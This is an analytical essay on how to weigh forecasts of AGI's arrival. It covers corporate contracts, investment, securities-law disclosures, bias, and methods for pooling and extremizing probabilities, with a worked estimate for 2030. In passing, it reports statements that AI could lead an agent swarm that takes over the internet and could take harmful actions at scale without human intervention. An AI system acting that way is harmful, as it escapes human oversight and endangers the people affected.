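Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have ended its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so both companies had a financial interest in how AGI was defined. Microsoft invested billions of dollars under those terms. It may have thought that AGI was unlikely to arrive before it had earned its money back, or that OpenAI could never enforce the clause. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in February 2025, while the clause was still in force.

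Musk also used the clause in his lawsuit. In his first complaint, he asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His claim wasn't a disinterested assessment of GPT-4, and a denial from Microsoft wouldn't have been one either.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models made after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI still had a reason to claim AGI early, until a change to its payments in April 2026 removed that reason.

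In April, OpenAI gave up its right to stop paying Microsoft once a panel verified AGI. That right was worth more the sooner OpenAI expected AGI. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year until the end of 2030. If it thought the panel had a 50% chance of verifying AGI by the end of 2027, the right was worth 0.5 × 3 × $10 billion, or $15 billion. At a 5% chance, it was worth only $1.5 billion. A company confident of early AGI should therefore have demanded a lot in return. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did, because the same deal changed other terms. OpenAI may also have expected AGI soon but doubted that the panel would agree with it.

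The change also affects how to interpret Altman's statement in August that OpenAI would have an internal system it calls AGI by the end of 2026. A year earlier, critics could have suspected OpenAI of preparing to escape its obligations to Microsoft. OpenAI no longer has that motive, but the panel would no longer review a formal declaration either, so Altman risks less by making the statement.

### Company spending

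Sarma and colleagues treat investment as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure in 2025. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, cost about $500 million over a decade. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

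Companies are spending real money on data centres, but they don't have to believe in early AGI to do so. A company might need the computers to serve more customers, or it might fear its rivals. Suppose a $100 billion data centre would save a company from losing $1 trillion if AGI arrived soon and a competitor had it first. The data centre is worth building if that has more than a 10% chance of happening, so a board that thinks AGI will probably not arrive soon could still approve it.

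Sarma and colleagues add that the largest investors are often the companies that predict the earliest arrival of AGI, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. These companies also have few other places to invest so much money.

When a company spends less than its leader's forecast seems to justify, that can also indicate how confident the leader is in the forecast. Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei in 2026 why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power, and Amodei answered that the company could go bankrupt if revenue came a year later than expected. This is consistent with his public dates if he is confident about what AI will be able to do but unsure how fast customers will pay for it. It also shows that he didn't consider his forecast certain enough to risk the company on.

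### Securities law as a test of sincerity

Under American law, a company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, and buyers can sue if it contains an important falsehood, even if nobody intended to deceive them. The regulator doesn't vouch for the contents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns on its cover that claiming the regulator has approved the document's accuracy is a criminal offence.

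Courts call vague, optimistic statements "puffery" and assume that no reasonable investor relies on them. "We are close to AGI", without a definition or a date, would probably count as puffery, so a leader can repeat it in interviews at little legal risk.

The Supreme Court set out a rule for opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, such as never having consulted a lawyer. The rule closely matches two questions a listener should ask about an AGI forecast, whether the speaker believes it and what it is based on.

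A 1995 law gives additional protection to forecasts by companies that are already public. This "safe harbour" generally applies if the company includes meaningful warnings or if investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. It excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for the statements in its prospectus. Courts may still decide that specific warnings made a forecast harmless, which is one reason prospectuses contain so many of them.

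A company therefore takes a much greater risk by promising too much in a prospectus than by warning too much. Before Anthropic's filing became public, the Miami Herald suggested that the company's warning would prove sincere if its language about slowing down got through legal review and appeared among the risk factors. But lawyers have good reason to keep such language even if they think the danger is remote, so its inclusion is weak evidence of sincerity.

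The length of a company's risk warnings is also a poor measure of sincere belief. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400 words, and few people would conclude from this that Quantinuum expects its computers to threaten humanity.

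### Anthropic's filings and its leaders' statements

In 2026 Anthropic's leaders publicly stated their expectations in the same months that the company described its prospects to investors. The table includes statements from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) and Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The wording of the filings comes from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

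| Date in 2026 | Audience | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| May | the press | co-founder Jack Clark sees a chance of over 60% that AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 |
| June | the public | powerful AI is likely if current trends hold for "only a year or two longer" |
| September | the public | within 6 to 12 months, AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet |
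| 26 October | investors | the company may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | investors | this has happened before, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for acceleration |
| 9 November | users of Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | investors | the company has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

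The public statements have dates, and the first includes a probability, but the filing's warnings are more general. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. This difference doesn't show that the leaders doubt their dates, because investors could sue over a date in a prospectus, and lawyers would have advised against including one whether or not the leaders believed it.

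The statement of 10 November is more informative because the company committed itself to something specific. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the doubling. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes the doubling or expects it. The company said it relied on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. This is compatible with the previous day's statement, which concerned only one model, Mythos 5.2.

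Anthropic made the statement nine days before its shares began trading, in a document the safe harbour didn't cover. Under *Omnicare*, investors could sue if the company's leaders didn't believe the statement. That makes insincerity less likely than in an interview, though the statement could also have benefited the company. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and a careful lawyer might disclose an uncertain judgement early so that nobody could later accuse the company of hiding it.

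It is harder to judge whether the belief is well founded. Zinner points out that the filing omits the size and timing of the expected acceleration and the names of the models that should cause it. The company also withheld its forecasts for future models when METR published its assessment of the recent pace. Even a correct forecast of acceleration wouldn't establish when AGI will arrive. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus had argued that the company's earlier evidence showed AI to be a useful tool for programmers, and that AGI would need new ideas as well as better code.

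The filing and the essays differ most in what they propose. According to Mowshowitz, the filing makes recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. On 30 November, Amodei asked lawmakers to limit the same process by making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

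Investors and lawmakers heard different plans based on the same forecast. Both plans make sense only if AI is about to speed up its own development, so they are some evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe the forecast. A company could hold both plans if it thought that slowing down works only when every developer does it. Anthropic's response if Congress required the 60 to 90 days would be a better test of its commitment to safety than of its belief in the forecast.

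### Why sincere leaders can still be biased

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies, join them and stay. Suppose that equally well-informed people have median estimates for AGI's arrival that follow a bell curve around 2045, with a standard deviation of six years, and that the 5% with the earliest dates go to work on AGI. Their estimates will average about 2033, even if all of them are sincere and none knows anything that the others don't. Interviewing more of them would give about the same average.

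A person's position can also change how she interprets evidence. In experiments by the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues in the 1990s, pairs of people read the same documents about a road accident and predicted how much a judge had awarded the victim. One played the victim and the other the defendant. Their predictions were more than twice as far apart when they learned their roles before reading the documents as when they learned them afterwards. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, so those who learned their roles first had probably misled themselves.

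Company leaders learn their roles long before they read the latest results. They have to persuade employees to work long hours and investors to wait for profits, and a leader who lost confidence in an early date would have to explain the change to both groups. Motivated reasoning can also push people known for doubting AI toward later dates. In both cases, the remedy is to ask for grounds that someone with the opposite interest would accept.

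### What leaders may know

Leaders have information that outsiders lack. They see unreleased models, the results of failed experiments and how much faster their own researchers work, and they know which purchases of computing power are certain to go ahead. This information should help them most in forecasting the next year or so, because they can see from unreleased models what customers will soon be able to use. It is much less useful for judging whether AI progress will require a new idea in 2029.

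Inside knowledge has limits even in the short run. Anthropic admitted in its amended filing that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. If the people with the best data noticed that acceleration late, their confidence about the next one deserves some caution.

A listener can distinguish inside knowledge from bias by asking for something she can check. A leader who has surprising results can publish them, show them to an independent evaluator or predict next year's results in public. A company that does none of these may be hiding weak evidence or protecting strong evidence from its competitors. Amodei has proposed that the law require embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They could report whether the confidential evidence supports a leader's forecast without revealing the company's methods.

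## Combining several estimates into one judgement

In December 2026 a reader can find a company leader who expects AGI by 2029, an expert panel whose median is about 2057, and a forecasting group that thinks 2027 is about as likely as not. She may still need a single number, for instance to decide whether to fund a four-year safety programme. She can get one in four steps:

1. Restate each estimate as a probability of the same event by the same date, under the same conditions.
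2. Judge the grounds for each estimate and the past record of whoever made it.
3. Adjust each probability for known faults, and write down the size of the adjustment and the reason for it.
4. Pool the results, giving less weight to sources that repeat one another.

### Three ways to pool

If three sources estimate the probability of the same event at 60%, 35% and 12%, the arithmetic mean is 35.7% and the median is 35%. Converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), gives 1.5, 0.538 and 0.136. The geometric mean of these odds is the cube root of their product, 0.479, which corresponds to a probability of about 32%.

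The three answers are close here because none of the probabilities is extreme, but they differ much more when one is. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1%, which is far too high. The median is still 1 in 100 million, and the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. In other cases, though, the person who disagrees may be the only one who looked up the answer, and you can't tell from the estimates alone whether that person is mistaken or better informed.

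That example comes from the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that defends the arithmetic mean. Its main argument is that probabilities of exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%. Suppose AGI will come before 2031, between 2031 and 2050, or later (if ever). Three experts each give 50% to a different one of these periods and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives each period a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. Rescaling the figures to 100% makes the probability of AGI before 2031 depend on whether anyone also asked about the later periods. The mean is also the right choice when exactly one source has a sound method and the reader has no idea which.

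The geometric mean handles new evidence better because it gives the same result whether the estimates are updated before or after pooling. Suppose all three sources agree that a piece of news has a likelihood ratio of 3. With the geometric mean, both orders give 59%. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 58% and pooling first gives 62%. Commenters on the essay also report that the median and the geometric mean have both scored better than the arithmetic mean on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus. That is a fair reason to prefer either of them for one event and one date, but the arithmetic mean is safer for a whole timeline.

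### When to extremize

Any average of several forecasts lies between the lowest and the highest, but the right combined estimate sometimes lies outside that range. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a coin drawn at random from a pair, one fair and one two-headed. Two forecasters each see it land heads once, so each should put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. The combined estimate should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they saw different flips.

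Forecasters therefore sometimes extremize, which means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. They commonly do this by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. In the coin example the odds are 2 to 1, and squaring them gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5. The right amount depends on how much information the sources share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot.

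Squaring the odds would turn the 32% from the earlier example into 19%. For AGI, that could be badly wrong even if the sources were independent, because squaring moves the estimate away from 50%, when it should move away from the probability the experts started with. Suppose two experts start at 10%, find separate evidence, and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, so together they should raise the odds from 1/9 to 1, a probability of 50%. Squaring the odds of their shared answer gives 10%, which is where they started. Someone who starts from a low base rate for AGI by 2030, such as Davidson's, should treat several independent forecasts of 25% as a reason to go above 25%.

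### How many sources there really are

Forecasts of AGI are far from independent. Panellists, traders and company leaders look at the same benchmark scores, and many of them read METR's reports and each other's essays. Some people also contribute to more than one forecast. 80,000 Hours lists the forecasting team Samotsvety as a separate group of experts, but one of its leaders, Eli Lifland, also helped to write *AI 2027*.

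The formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), used earlier to convert related forecasting misses into an equivalent number of independent ones, also works for sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Five equally good sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones (5/3.4). A hundred would be worth less than 1.7, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the value of one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

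Nobody has measured ρ for AGI forecasts, but figures from other fields are high. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, attribute the overlap to factors such as shared data and similar ways of weighing it. In one study they cite, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of sports, economic and medical forecasts found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the formula needs correlations between errors, and forecasts also correlate when experts are all right.

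Agreement among similar experts can also mislead. INSEAD Knowledge points out that the narrow spread of their answers makes the question look more settled than it is. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and compute models as "independent" methods, and say that the shift towards earlier dates in all of them strengthens the signal. The shared shift adds only a little if ChatGPT and what followed caused it in all three.

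A reader with time for one more source should therefore choose one unlike those already consulted. Broomell and Budescu cite a 1978 result by Robin Hogarth that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation between the group's judgements can improve the combined judgement more than adding a more accurate expert. Davidson's reference classes, which don't use benchmarks, are more useful in this respect than a fifth forecast based on METR's chart.

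### A worked assessment for the end of 2030

The event in this example is the arrival of AGI, as LEAP defines it, by 31 December 2030. In short, a system on sale at a limited price must outperform the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. The three sources are Demis Hassabis, LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project.

| Source | Step | Chance by end of 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
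| Hassabis | "two to three years", said in October 2026 | none given | published |
| | read as a median wait of 2.5 years | 69% | judgement |
| | wait doubled | 44% | judgement, guided by leaders' record |
| LEAP experts | 80% × 25% = 20% by 2039 | none given | published |
| | curve extended back to 2030 | 5% | judgement |
| | progress twice as fast as they expected | 12% | judgement, guided by their record |
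| AI Futures Project | 35% to 65% before 2028 | none given | published |
| | midpoint extended to 2030 | 80% | judgement |
| | allowance for a deliberate slowdown | 70% | judgement |
| | allowance for a smaller speed-up | 50% | judgement |

**Hassabis.** If the median wait is 2.5 years and the yearly chance is constant, the chance of AGI within the 4.2 years from October 2026 to the end of 2030 is 1 − 2^(−4.2/2.5), or 69%. Todd's rule for leaders multiplies the wait by 1 to 3. Doubling it gives 44%, and tripling it gives 32%. Lowering the adjusted figures further because an interview is only weak evidence of what a leader believes (a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the earlier example) would correct for exaggeration twice, since Todd's factor is based on what leaders said.

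**LEAP's experts.** As titotal showed, the panel's 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030 is an expected share of panellists, not a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute published no 2030 figure for AGI, so the reader has to estimate one from the figures for later years. A straight line from zero in spring 2026 to 20% at the end of 2039 gives 7%, and a lognormal curve through the 2039 and 2050 figures gives 2%. The example uses 5%. The panel's record suggests a correction between none, as with GDP, and the factor of four by which Todd underestimated progress on FrontierMath. If progress is twice as fast as the panel expected, the two curves give 14% and 11%, and the example uses 12%.

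**The AI Futures Project.** After looking at several models, Lifland and colleagues judge that there is an 80% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work by the end of 2030. Most of their methods predict that AI will take over AI research by mid-2028, so 80% leaves a one-in-five chance that something fundamental is wrong. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If there is a 25% chance of one, and a 40% chance of AGI if it happens, the figure becomes 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. Their forecast also relies on METR's central estimate of progress at Anthropic, which their own model had not predicted. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, 30% seems more reasonable. Weighting 70% and 30% equally gives 50%.

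Hassabis and the AI Futures Project both describe a system at least as capable as LEAP's, but neither requires it to be on sale at a given price. The first difference would tend to make arrival later, and the second would tend to make it earlier. Treating these effects as cancelling out, as the example does, is another judgement.

| Weights: Hassabis, LEAP, AI Futures Project | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
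|---|---|---|
| equal | 35% | 32% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 30% | 26% |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 44% | 42% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 19% | 17% |

With equal weights, the median is just Hassabis's adjusted figure of 44%, which shows that a median of three estimates can be of little use. The weights in the second row are the most defensible. They give Hassabis and the AI Futures Project half the weight combined, because both probably rely on recent evidence of AI speeding up research inside the leading companies. The combined estimate is then somewhat under 30%. Extremizing it would be a mistake because the sources share so much evidence.

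The adjustments affect the result far more than the method of pooling. The lowest figures mentioned above (32%, 2% and 30%), with the weights that favour the panel, give a mean of 8%. The highest figures that still allow for a slowdown (69%, 14% and 70%), with the weights that favour the other two, give a mean of 64%. A reader who reports "about 30%" should also report the range of 8% to 64%. Anyone who disagrees can then point to a row in the table, such as the doubled pace for LEAP, and say what it should be.

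### Whom to weight

People close to the technology see the next systems early and have a good recent record, so some would give their estimates the most weight. But their careers and incentives favour early dates, and their inside knowledge helps less in predicting 2030 than in predicting next year.

People with the best forecasting scores disagree about when AGI will arrive, so giving them the most weight, as others would, still leaves a choice between their estimates. 80,000 Hours compares two groups who used Metaculus's definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Samotsvety had studied AI much more closely and answered after ChatGPT came out, but its members were also more likely to have joined because they were interested in AI.

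80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group without relying on any one, and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out. This is the fairest reading of the track records so far, since no group has been tested on a question like AGI. But "a realistic possibility" could mean 8% or 64%, and some decisions depend on the difference.

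### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than planning around a single estimate. Agencies should prepare for futures that are plausible, serious and not yet provided for, including an early arrival of AGI, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Agencies should also decide in advance what would make them change course. Security measures would depend on what AI systems can do, help for workers would depend on observed job losses, and investment in innovation would continue whatever the timeline.

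They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. To judge whether a new law would change the chance of AGI by some date, a minister could compare two forecasts, one with the law and one without. A single estimate of 20% doesn't allow that comparison.

Planners can't do without probabilities altogether. Calling a scenario plausible already means giving it more than a negligible chance, and a government that can afford to prepare for only three of ten scenarios has to rank them somehow. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. Leaving other benefits aside, it is worth funding if the chance is above 10%, as it is for nearly the whole range from 8% to 64%. If the programme cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and the decision would depend on how the estimates were weighted.

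80,000 Hours makes a similar point with an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. The experts' disagreement is not a good reason to board it. The example is persuasive partly because passengers lose little by staying on the ground. When preparation is cheap, as with drafting emergency plans or paying for independent tests of AI systems, a rough probability is enough and the advice to plan over scenarios works well. For expensive measures that are hard to reverse, planners need to know which adjustments put the probability above the threshold, and what evidence would change those adjustments.
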